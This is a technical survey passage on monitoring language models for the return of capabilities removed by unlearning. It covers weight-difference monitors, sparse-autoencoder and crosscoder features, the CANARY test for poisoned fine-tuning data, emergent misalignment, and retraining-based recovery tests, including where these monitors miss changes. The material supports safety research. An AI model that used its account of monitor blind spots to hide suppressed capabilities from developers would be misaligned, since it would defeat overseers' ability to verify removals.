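Xu and colleagues made 100 removals in a row at three learning rates. To summarise the change inside the model, they took the two directions in which the original model's hidden states varied most and measured how far the average hidden state had moved in the plane of those two directions. The table gives this distance, averaged over layers, for gradient ascent. They retrained on the forget set.

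| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after removal | Distance after removal | Forget-set accuracy after retraining | Distance after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

Before retraining, the distance distinguished the model that could not recover from the two that could. But the one that could not had also lost nearly all of its accuracy on the retain set, which was still only 1.8% after retraining. Its large distance was therefore a sign of a ruined model, not of thorough removal of the chosen knowledge.

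In another experiment, closer to a targeted removal, the researchers used WAGLE, which restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. This moved the forget-set hidden states by 11.8, and retraining on half of the retain set raised forget-set accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%, a recovered fraction of 0.22. Yet the table shows complete recovery at a distance of 11.5. The retraining data probably explain much of the difference, since the WAGLE model was not retrained on any of the forget set, and in the main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. The researchers therefore call the result only "seemingly irreversible" and say that their measures predict recovery for a fixed amount and source of retraining data.

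### Behaviour changes before the representation does

Luo and colleagues found that models lose a behaviour before they lose its representation, so similarity scores may stay high after a capability is removed. They could measure this delay easily because they used an artificial grammar and knew exactly which rules a model had learned.

Each sequence in the grammar starts as one of 24 symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol can expand into a pair of lower-level symbols by any of six rules, and four rounds of expansion produce 16 tokens. The six rules for a symbol are synonyms, and no pair belongs to two symbols, so every sequence has only one reading. The researchers then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model only on sequences that used the remaining synonyms.

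They measured whether a model still treated the deleted synonyms as synonyms. Take a sequence x that uses only the remaining rules, and make a copy x′ in which one symbol expands by a deleted rule instead. Let h(x) be the hidden state just before the last prediction, with each of its d numbers rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overlap is

q = (1/d) · average of [h(x) · h(x′)].

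The overlap is close to 1 if the model represents both versions in the same way. For comparison, the researchers also swapped in a different symbol to measure the overlap expected between sequences with different meanings.

The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, starting with those closest to the visible tokens. When three synonyms remained, each more abstract level took about √3 times as long as the level below it. The overlap stayed near 1 long after the model had stopped producing the rules, then fell at about the same time for every level tested.

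The researchers attributed the eventual loss to random variation in the weight updates. To test this, they changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The overlap fell on the same schedule, as this explanation predicts. Pulling the weights gently back towards their pretrained values delayed the loss, and a stronger pull prevented it, although the model still stopped producing the deleted rules. A developer who uses such a pull to protect general abilities may therefore also preserve a suppressed one.

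The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning, retrained each on the full grammar, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the choices (originally 50%). For checkpoints whose outputs had changed but whose representation had not, the three higher levels came back much faster than a new model could learn them. For the last checkpoint, only the highest level came back faster than in a new model, and the other three took longer. The lowest level never came back faster, because a new model learns it almost at once. These times come from a single run.

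Relearning began to slow down while probes could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly. Continued fine-tuning made those rules less and less probable, and retraining had to undo that as well. So two checkpoints can have equally intact representations and still need different amounts of training to relearn the rules.

Late in fine-tuning, when the researchers gave the model half a sequence to complete, the share of deleted rules at the top level rose again, which could easily be mistaken for a return of the removed capability. The model could no longer identify the symbol behind a first half written with deleted rules, so it chose the second half without regard to it and sometimes hit on a deleted rule by chance. Far more of the completions broke the grammar altogether. A developer who sees a removed answer reappear should also check whether nonsense answers have become more common.

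Results on real text were similar, but on a shorter timescale. The researchers trained a 34-million-parameter model on passages that mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100. When they reintroduced French at step 100, the model recovered almost immediately. When they waited until step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as learning French took for a model that had seen only English. In larger code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they saw this delay between losing a behaviour and losing the ability to recover it quickly only in limited cases. They have not tested deliberate unlearning.

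The overlap may be a better basis for monitoring than CKA, because it tests one distinction that depends on the removed knowledge. A developer could write pairs of passages that are identical except that each uses a different name for the same restricted item, along with control pairs whose names refer to different items. If the hidden states for the matching names grow closer than those for the controls, the checkpoint may be relearning that the names refer to the same item. Nobody has tried this on a removed subject yet.

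### Changes in sensitivity

TRIAGE, the test by Ataee and Triantafillou of how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to a text, relies on a measure called Concept Fisher. For weight i and a set of texts, its value is

F_i = average over the texts of (∂L/∂θ_i)²,

where L is the prediction error on a text and θ_i is the weight. Collecting these values into one long list F, the researchers compare the original and the unlearned model by

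shift = 100% · ‖F_original − F_unlearned‖ / ‖F_original‖.

Each unlearned model falls into one of four classes, based on its shifts on the forget set, the adjacent set and general text. The table lists the classes in the order the tests are applied, with an example of each from Llama-3.1-8B. RSV is one of three methods that barely changed this model.

| Class | Test | Example | Shift: forget | Shift: adjacent | Shift: general |
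|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts below 1.5% | RSV | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Globally destructive | General shift above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two | Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% |
| Partially localized | Adjacent shift smaller than forget shift | RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| Collateral dominant | Adjacent shift at least as large as forget shift | NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% |

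The class depends on both the method and the model. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr. The 0.75 threshold is also specific to these experiments, and the researchers chose it because it fell in a natural gap in their results.

They then retrained 11 of the unlearned models with a fixed budget and measured how much accuracy on the forget set came back. The forget-set shift had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the recovery, so models with larger shifts tended to recover more. Siddiqui and colleagues found the opposite pattern using a different measure, with image classifiers resisting relearning better when their weights had moved further. The TRIAGE comparison also includes three no-op models that had lost almost nothing and so had almost nothing to regain.

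Those three account for part of the correlation. The five models that changed without collapsing had forget-set shifts between 6.06% and 7.60%, yet regained from 5.9 to 30.2 percentage points. The shift can show that an update affected the forget set, but it does little to predict how much of the knowledge will return. RMU, the only partially localized method on this model, regained 27.4 points.

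Ataee and Triantafillou describe a large shift as "evidence of structural change, not proof that the underlying knowledge was removed". The model may have suppressed the knowledge or may express it by another route. The three destructive models in the retraining test regained at most 1.2 points, but that was because their general abilities had collapsed, as the shift on general text had already shown.

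A developer could recalculate the shift from the original model at every checkpoint and check whether it falls on the forget set but not on general text. TRIAGE has so far measured models only right after unlearning, so it is unknown whether the shift would fall before the model's answers changed.

### Comparing the weights directly

All of these measures require the developer to supply text on the removed subject. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights instead, and look for the directions that fine-tuning changed most. For one weight table W, they calculate

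ΔW = W_after − W_before = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

A singular value decomposition splits the change in the weights into separate parts. Part i has size σ_i, responds to the input direction v_i, and adds the direction u_i to the layer's output. The researchers keep the 20 largest parts from each of two weight matrices per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the hidden states and each u_i. They then flag any new prompt that produces a similarity outside any of these ranges.

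In tests on three unlearned models, a flag counted if it was raised at any point up to the end of the model's reply. The method flagged 91.0% of questions about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the novels and 95.4% of harmful requests in a circuit-breaker model, but only 36.2% of questions on the removed subjects in Zephyr after RMU. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 1.8%.

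A flag means that a prompt touches something the fine-tuning changed, not that the model can answer it. But the same directions can help reveal suppressed knowledge. Adjusting Zephyr's hidden states along them recovered 76.9% of its biosecurity performance and 38.6% of its cybersecurity performance on WMDP (apparently as shares of the points lost).

To check whether a removed capability has returned, a developer could subtract the weights saved just after removal from the current ones, which isolates what later training has changed. The conversations with the most extreme scores along the resulting directions would suggest which subjects that training affected. If many of them concern the removed subject, the developer should follow up with canary questions and a retraining test. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test this use, but for the model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, they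 found many conversations about Harry Potter among those with the most extreme scores.

The method needs no labelled examples, but it needs both sets of weights and a large supply of ordinary conversations. The researchers prove that with t directions and n conversations, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% by this bound would require 256,000 conversations. For the tests on unlearned models, the researchers first filtered the removed subjects out of these conversations, because leaving them in would have widened the normal ranges to include those subjects. When they searched for unknown changes by reading extreme conversations, they could find only behaviours that occurred somewhere in the sample.

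A small amount of training text may also leave no visible direction. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of sampled examples in the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an openly published model, were political, but a search of the descriptions of the model's directions found none about politics. A few documents on a removed subject, scattered through a long run of continued pretraining, could be just as hard to find among the largest weight changes.

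## Tracking individual neurons and features

CKA may barely change when a single specialised capability returns, so a developer can also track smaller parts of the network. These can be neurons, which are the individual units of a layer, or features, which are patterns that a second network learns to identify in the hidden states.

### Where a pruned concept returned

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, pruned the neurons most closely tied to one concept, retrained the models and tracked where the concept came back. They also made an early call to monitor models for the return of removed concepts.

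They used three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, and fine-tuned each for three epochs to label the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The concept to remove was place names. To find the neurons that carried it, they ran labelled sentences through the model and calculated for each neuron

r = |average activation on place names − average activation on other words|.

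They ranked all neurons by r and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they retrained the model on the same news articles for eight epochs and examined it every two epochs. The table gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the names and makes few false identifications.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
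|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. To find where the concept was now represented, the researchers ranked the neurons again and scored each one's saliency by its rank, with the top 100 scoring 1.0. Before pruning, layer 6, the last layer, had the largest share of the neurons scoring above 0.5, at 22.1%. After retraining, its share was 9.0%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20.1%. In GPT-2, the concept spread more evenly across the layers.

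A second score, similarity, compares what a neuron originally responded to with what it responded to after retraining. The researchers took the five words that activated the neuron most at each stage, converted them to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averaged the lists for each stage, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages. In DistilBERT, neurons that came to respond to place names tended to score above 0.5, meaning that they had already responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" alongside "Bronze" and "Egyptian". The researchers caution that the link between similarity and relearning is loose.

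A developer who watched only the pruned neurons would have missed this return, because other neurons took over the concept, many of them in earlier layers. Developers therefore need to rank the whole network again at every checkpoint, and they should also keep the raw values of r. Saliency is only a rank, so some neurons will always score 1.0, even in a model that has lost the concept completely. Saliency can show where a concept is strongest but not whether it has returned.

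The DistilBERT result is weaker evidence about removed knowledge than it seems, because the model could have learned the task again during retraining. The retraining articles contained thousands of labelled place names, and the model had needed only three epochs to learn the task the first time. The pruning was also far from selective, since the F1 score for all names fell as steeply as the score for place names alone, which dropped from 0.959 to 0.049.

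In DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons did much less damage than pruning the same number of random neurons, which suggests that the ranking had not found the neurons the model relied on. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of high-scoring neurons in this model's last layer before pruning, 25.8% and 7.0%. The shift towards earlier layers is therefore best supported for DistilBERT.

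### Following one set of features

Neurons are awkward to monitor because many of them, like the one in layer 5, respond to several unrelated things. They can still be informative, as when Shone and Dunlap reset a few dozen and suppressed answers came back. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a second network that rewrites a hidden state h as a long list f, in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

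f = the k largest values of (W_enc·h + b_enc), with the rest set to zero

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

Training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close to h as possible. Each position in f is a feature that adds its own direction to ĥ when active. People work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

To compare checkpoints, a developer can train one autoencoder on the original model and use it on the hidden states of every later checkpoint, so that each feature keeps its number and its direction. Training a new autoencoder for each checkpoint would make the features hard to match, because autoencoders that start from different random weights learn partly different features (He, Shen and colleagues, *Learning to Read Out*, 2026).

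In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a single autoencoder in this way to study a side effect of fine-tuning, in which a model trained on insecure code or bad medical advice starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose. They tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the original model's hidden states, and selected ten that strongly increased malicious answers. Subtracting these directions in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona".

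This feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Tests of the model's answers found no malicious ones until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore gave an earlier warning, but the researchers had found it by studying models that already misbehaved.

A developer who removes a capability has a similar advantage, because the original model still has that capability. The developer can compare the original model with the model just after removal to find the features that weakened most, then check that suppressing them in the original model stops it from answering the canary questions. If those features strengthen at a later checkpoint, the capability may be returning.

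Training on neighbouring material could also strengthen some of the tracked neurons or features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) handles a similar problem by fine-tuning a second model on harmless data from the same domain, so that changes due to the domain alone cancel out. For monitoring, the second model could be a copy of the post-removal model trained on the adjacent set.

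An autoencoder trained on the original model can go out of date, like a frozen probe. Wang and colleagues studied only brief fine-tuning and say longer training may require other tools.

### CANARY

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, combines the changes in many features into a single score for each checkpoint. The method has nothing to do with canary questions. Its purpose is to detect whether someone has mixed harmful examples into a model's fine-tuning data, and it has six steps:

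1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of the base model at a middle layer.
2. Exaggerate the difference between the base and fine-tuned models, and note which features this weakens most. These mainly reflect formatting, punctuation and tone, and the later steps ignore them.
3. Run 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through both models (the "two forward passes"), and subtract the base model's hidden state at the last token from the fine-tuned model's.
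4. Put this difference through the autoencoder, set the ignored features to zero, and rebuild the difference from the others.
5. Calculate the squared length of the result for each prompt, and average over the prompts.
6. Raise an alarm if the average is more than two standard deviations above the mean for harmlessly fine-tuned models.

In symbols, the score for a prompt is

S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_tuned − h_base)))‖²,

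where Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder and mask sets the ignored features to zero.

In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, of which 1% to 20% was harmful. Even at 1%, the score separated these models from harmlessly fine-tuned ones with an AUROC of 1.000. A test of the models' written answers detected nothing below 7.5% harmful data, though it amplified the effects of fine-tuning to bring out rare behaviour. CANARY did not react to fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens (AUROC about 0.5). In a run with 5% harmful data, the score crossed the alarm threshold at the first saved checkpoint, while a clean run stayed below it.

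Comparing the two models' output probabilities, a simpler test, might have done better than using their written answers. When Parekh used CANARY for another task, telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, and comparing output probabilities did equally well. Parekh does not report how well that comparison detects a checkpoint trained on 1% harmful data.

The score is also a poor guide to how much harmful data a model was trained on. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% harmful data and 3.67 at 20%. These results contradict Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share, which assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the share.

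The four models in the study had only 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and Parekh ran the 1% test only on the smallest. At 5%, three of the four reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, but SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82, because its scores varied much more even without harmful data. Fine-tuning the smallest model with a small LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move, lowered its AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

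CANARY checks for harm that training has newly added, and Parekh did not test it on a returning capability. To adapt it, a developer could compare the current checkpoint with the model just after removal, using prompts on the removed subject. The developer could set the threshold using copies of the post-removal model trained on harmless data. The copies should train for about as long as the real model, since hidden states may drift further in a longer run.

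The score is a length, so it rises whichever way the features move. A developer who still has the original model should also check whether the features are moving back towards their values in that model.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns from several checkpoints at once. It reads the hidden states of all the checkpoints for the same text, produces one shared list of features, and rebuilds each checkpoint's hidden state with a separate set of directions:

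f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,c·h_c + b), summed over the checkpoints c

ĥ_c = W_dec,c·f + b_c.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training favours lists with few active features. Each feature keeps its number at every checkpoint, but its direction and strength can change, so a crosscoder copes better with long training than an autoencoder fitted only to the original model. To see which of two checkpoints a feature belongs to, researchers usually compare the lengths of its two directions, d₁ and d₂:

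relative norm = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖).

A value near 0 means the feature is mostly in the first checkpoint, a value near 1 means it is mostly in the second, and 0.5 means both have it equally.

A developer could look for returning features by training a crosscoder on the original model, the model just after removal and the current checkpoint. A returning feature should be strong in the original model, weak just after removal and strong again in the current checkpoint.

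In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found features with a similar pattern in ordinary pretraining, where nobody had removed anything. They trained crosscoders on groups of three checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter models and studied how the models choose verbs that agree with their subjects. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero at each checkpoint would change the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, then divided the size of each effect by the total for all three checkpoints.

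In Pythia-1B, a feature for the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55 after 1 billion tokens of training, 0.10 after 4 billion and 0.34 after 286 billion. For a feature that detects "man", the shares were 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. Other features whose shares fell and then rose often responded to random tokens or punctuation, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of a return. Features also kept changing between the last two checkpoints, although accuracy had levelled off. Anyone monitoring checkpoints would need to know how much features change in these ways during harmless training.

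*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to predict the side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning. Its tool, MNEME, runs about 200 million tokens of general text through the original and modified models and trains a crosscoder on their activations. It identifies the features that grew stronger or weaker after the change. A language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most, and groups the descriptions by subject.

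The researchers compared these predictions with side effects they had measured, such as lower scores in particular MMLU subjects after RMU. They also asked GPT-4o to guess the side effects knowing only the subject of the training. The accuracies in the paper's introduction differ from those in its detailed results, so the table gives both.

| Side effect | MNEME, introduction | MNEME, detailed results | GPT-4o's guess |
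|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects damaged by unlearning for WMDP | up to 95% | 92% to 98% | much lower |
| Malicious answers after training on insecure code | 50% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| Weaker safety after training on ten examples of obedience | 85% for both kinds of fine-tuning | 82.2% | 37.1% |
| Weaker safety after training on ordinary instructions | 85% for both kinds of fine-tuning | 92.9% | 94.1% |

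GPT-4o's guess was slightly better than MNEME's for ordinary instructions. The detailed figures in the last three rows seem to come from tests in which every case was a real side effect, so they don't measure how often MNEME raises false alarms.

Stronger unlearning left more of the features weaker in the unlearned model than in the original. A returning capability might reverse this shift.

### Small changes and misleading features

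An ordinary crosscoder can miss a narrow change because it can use only a limited number of features for each text, and common features help it rebuild the hidden states more than a rare, slightly altered one does. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves 80% of the features for differences between two models and trains them to predict how the hidden states differ. Its training data also includes both models' answers to general prompts, where differences between the models are easier to see.

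Researchers tested this method on ten models with narrow changes, including one that had learned a false fact about baking. In all ten, the method found a feature that influenced the changed behaviour, whereas older crosscoders did so in four to six. When the researchers compared two identical copies of a model, the relative norms of the reserved features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce a false difference.

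Finding a feature doesn't prove that a model holds the knowledge. The original model had never learned the false fact, but it endorsed that fact too when the researchers steered it by adding the baking feature's direction. The added direction had supplied the information, as copied hidden states can.

Relative norms can mislead as well. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports that relative norms are noisy and that many features they assign to one model represent concepts both models share. Its method learns the change that fine-tuning makes to each layer's calculations, so every feature it finds reflects a change. The method can only compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

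After data filtering, a developer would have to compare two separately trained models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for pairs such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It uses 100 million matched pairs of hidden states and reserves some features for one model only. The developer would then need to test these features on the removed subject to see which reflect the filtering.

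### Lost features and misread features

A feature can fade, or it can stay in the hidden states while later calculations stop using it correctly. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) looked for both in image classifiers that learned five tasks in turn. They used a crosscoder trained on the classifiers' five successive versions. Accuracy on old tasks fell as the classifiers learned new ones, but the features for the old tasks remained active.

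To find the cause, the researchers built a new final layer that read each old task's features along their current directions. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly with the others, so fading seemed to be the main problem. The two earlier layers they examined gained strength during the same training, which is another reason to monitor other layers besides the one where a capability used to be. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

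The difference matters for monitoring because a small change to later layers might make a misread feature usable again. He and colleagues studied this at the last step of a language model, where the output weights turn the hidden state into a score for each token. If h is the hidden state and w is a token's list of output weights, the score is h·w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

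The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the output weights, and the third from both changing together. To separate them, the researchers kept a hidden state fixed and swapped the output weights. Given "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B predicted "is" as the next word. The same hidden state gave "are" when combined with the finished model's output weights.

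A developer could apply the original model's output weights to the current checkpoint's hidden states. If right answers to canary questions reappear, the removal probably acted mainly on the last step, which turns hidden states into outputs. The test would reveal nothing after RMU, because RMU leaves the output weights unchanged.

He and colleagues also fitted a crosscoder to the output weights of 32 checkpoints, without using any text. The same approach could show when the output weights for particular words start to change, but not what is happening in earlier layers.

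### Restoring features to test for suppression

A developer can put removed features back, instead of waiting for them to return, and see whether the rest of the network still responds. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods this way in *Suppression or Deletion*. They took an image classifier pretrained on a large image dataset, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and made it forget one, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active mainly on birds.

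They ran each picture through the original and unlearned models and changed the value of each bird feature in the unlearned model to

new value = unlearned value + α · (original value − unlearned value).

The remaining layers then processed the result. If the model recognised birds again, the researchers concluded that the method had only suppressed the information. SCRUB had lowered accuracy on birds to 6%, and restoring the features at any of the three layers tested raised it to 100%. Most other methods were also reversible in at least one layer. EU-K, which resets whole layers, stayed at 0%.

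The retraining result makes these conclusions less certain. A model fine-tuned again from the pretrained version, without any bird pictures, also rose from 0% to at least 95.7%. The researchers attribute this to what the model had learned in pretraining, which means it was not a true reference model.

The test may also have made restoration too easy. Setting α to 1 would return each feature to its original value, but the researchers set it to 10, which moves each feature ten times as far. Activating a feature that means "bird" also comes close to giving the later layers the answer. The 0% result for EU-K is also inconclusive, because the reset layers could represent birds along new directions that the old features don't capture.

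At each checkpoint, the developer could start with α at 0, raise it gradually, and record the smallest value that brings back the right answers. If that value falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over several checkpoints, the suppression may be weakening before the model's normal answers change. Restoring the same features in a reference model would show how much of the effect comes from the restoration itself. Jang and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so a developer would first have to show that the method works for a language model's knowledge.

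## Retraining a copy to test for hidden capability

Restoring features by hand shows whether a model's later layers can still use removed information. A more direct test is to retrain the model and see how quickly the capability comes back. The developer copies a checkpoint, trains the copy briefly on a small fixed dataset, asks the canary questions every few steps, and then deletes the copy. Plotting accuracy against training steps gives a recovery curve. If a later checkpoint's curve rises faster than the curve measured just after removal, the capability is closer to returning.

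*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) showed that two models with nearly identical outputs can learn the same capability at very different speeds. The researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model until their outputs almost matched. Canary questions could hardly have distinguished the two, but when the researchers trained both on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model.

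Speech models show a similar effect. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), models that had learned German and then lost it relearned it faster than models whose earlier language was English. Replacing the earliest layers reduced this advantage most, so those layers probably held much of what remained of the German.

A developer can summarise a recovery curve by the time the copy takes to reach a fixed score. The speech study counted steps to 70% accuracy, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) counts passes through the data until accuracy on the forgotten class reaches 90%. Some copies never reach the chosen score, so it also helps to record the recovered fraction, R, after a fixed number of steps. Measuring internal change is a poor substitute for retraining, since Ataee and Triantafillou found only a moderate correlation between the two.

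### Recovered knowledge and newly taught knowledge

If a copy regains a removed capability after retraining, the retraining may simply have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. A model that had lost the test facts should still get them wrong, so if it gets them right, its weights must still have held the answers.

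They ran this test on Llama 3 8B with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing, repeating it with a different split. Besides historical dates, they used MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU. The rate is more generous than R because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the retrained original scored 65% on four-choice questions, random guessing would give a score of 25% and a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about 0.8 of the way from guessing to the original. By either measure, most of the knowledge had survived.

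Two further experiments support the design. In one, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. Its best score on the unseen birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing. In the other, they deliberately hid birthdays by teaching them to the first half of a model's layers and then training only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

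The birthdays were also easier to remove than real knowledge. When the researchers taught them to a model in the ordinary way and then had the model unlearn them, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. This is another reason not to rely on planted facts alone.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which a developer cannot easily divide into independent facts.

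Later work found that questions about separate facts can share clues. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly, even though the model was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known about them. Before relying on a question set, a developer should therefore check that retraining doesn't raise the score of a model that never had the knowledge.

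Feng and colleagues also found that the result depends on how answers are scored. After retraining, unlearned versions of Zephyr largely regained the original score on WMDP biosecurity questions when they answered by letter. They recovered less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts, especially if they had been unlearned with NPO, so part of what returns may be the ability to choose a letter.

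However, new teaching cannot explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model's biosecurity score rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples from the retain set. The original model had scored 64.4%, so R was 0.94. Five examples could not have taught the model the answers to hundreds of questions.

### Reading a recovery curve

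*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) reports recovery curves for several removal methods, including the paper's own, LOCUS. LOCUS first finds the parts of a network that contribute most to hazardous answers. In those parts, it weakens the directions that separate hazardous questions from similar harmless ones, then applies a form of gradient ascent to a small share of the weights.

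The researchers retrained each unlearned model on 100 WMDP biosecurity questions, using LoRA. Qwen3-8B had originally scored 64.8%. Gradient ascent lowered its score to 38.9%, and 25 steps of retraining raised it to 61.0%, so

R = (61.0 − 38.9) / (64.8 − 38.9) = 22.1 / 25.9 = 0.85.

| Retraining steps | Gradient ascent: accuracy | Gradient ascent: R | LOCUS: accuracy | LOCUS: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
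| 0 | 38.9% | 0 | 37.8% | 0 |
| 10 | 52.4% | 0.52 | 40.1% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 61.0% | 0.85 | 44.5% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 63.8% | 0.96 | 51.2% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 64.5% | 0.99 | 58.4% | 0.76 |

The two removals looked about equally effective before retraining. But the gradient ascent model regained half of its lost points in about 10 steps, while the LOCUS model needed about 50. Das and Roy describe the recovery after LOCUS as "delayed rather than prevented".

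A probe would have made LOCUS look more thorough than it was. In the layers LOCUS had changed, probe accuracy was only about 31.5%, close to chance, yet 100 steps of retraining brought back three quarters of the lost points. After gradient ascent, probe accuracy was still about two thirds.

The same two curves can illustrate monitoring. Suppose a developer removes a capability with LOCUS, records the slower curve as the baseline and continues training. A later checkpoint still scores 38% on the canary questions, but a copy retrained for 25 steps reaches 61% instead of 44.5%. R at 25 steps has therefore risen from 0.25 to about 0.85, which is a clear warning. Later checkpoints will not always relearn faster, because long training can also slowly erode the representations behind a suppressed ability, as Luo and colleagues observed.

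The number of steps affects how clearly the curves differ. The gap in R between the two methods is about 0.6 at 25 steps but only 0.23 at 100, when both models have recovered most of what they lost. A developer should choose a step count at which the baseline model is only partway through recovery, and keep the whole curve in case later checkpoints recover much sooner.

Das and Roy did not retrain a reference model, so their curves include anything the models learned from the 100 questions. They also don't say whether they excluded those questions when measuring accuracy. The comparison between methods is more reliable than either curve alone, because every model received the same retraining.

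### Erasing the embeddings as well

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tested whether unlearned models relearn quickly because most removal methods leave the embeddings unchanged. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. Tokens with related meanings, such as "Hogwarts" and "wand", tend to share features in their embeddings. The paper's tool, EMBER, finds features tied to the removed concept and subtracts them from the embeddings of a small number of tokens.

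They removed 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, one at a time from two models. After each removal, they retrained the model on a few paragraphs about the concept and asked it 50 multiple-choice questions. Before removal, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 84.4% and Gemma-2-2B-it 73.3%. The table shows average accuracy after removal and after retraining, with R calculated from those figures. CRISP trains a model to suppress the sparse-autoencoder features most active on the concept.

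| Model and method | Without EMBER: removal → retraining | R | With EMBER: removal → retraining | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 22.8% → 70% | 0.77 | 22.2% → 47% | 0.40 |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% → 76% | 0.82 | 26.9% → 52% | 0.44 |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% → 56% | 0.42 | 29.9% → 47% | 0.39 |
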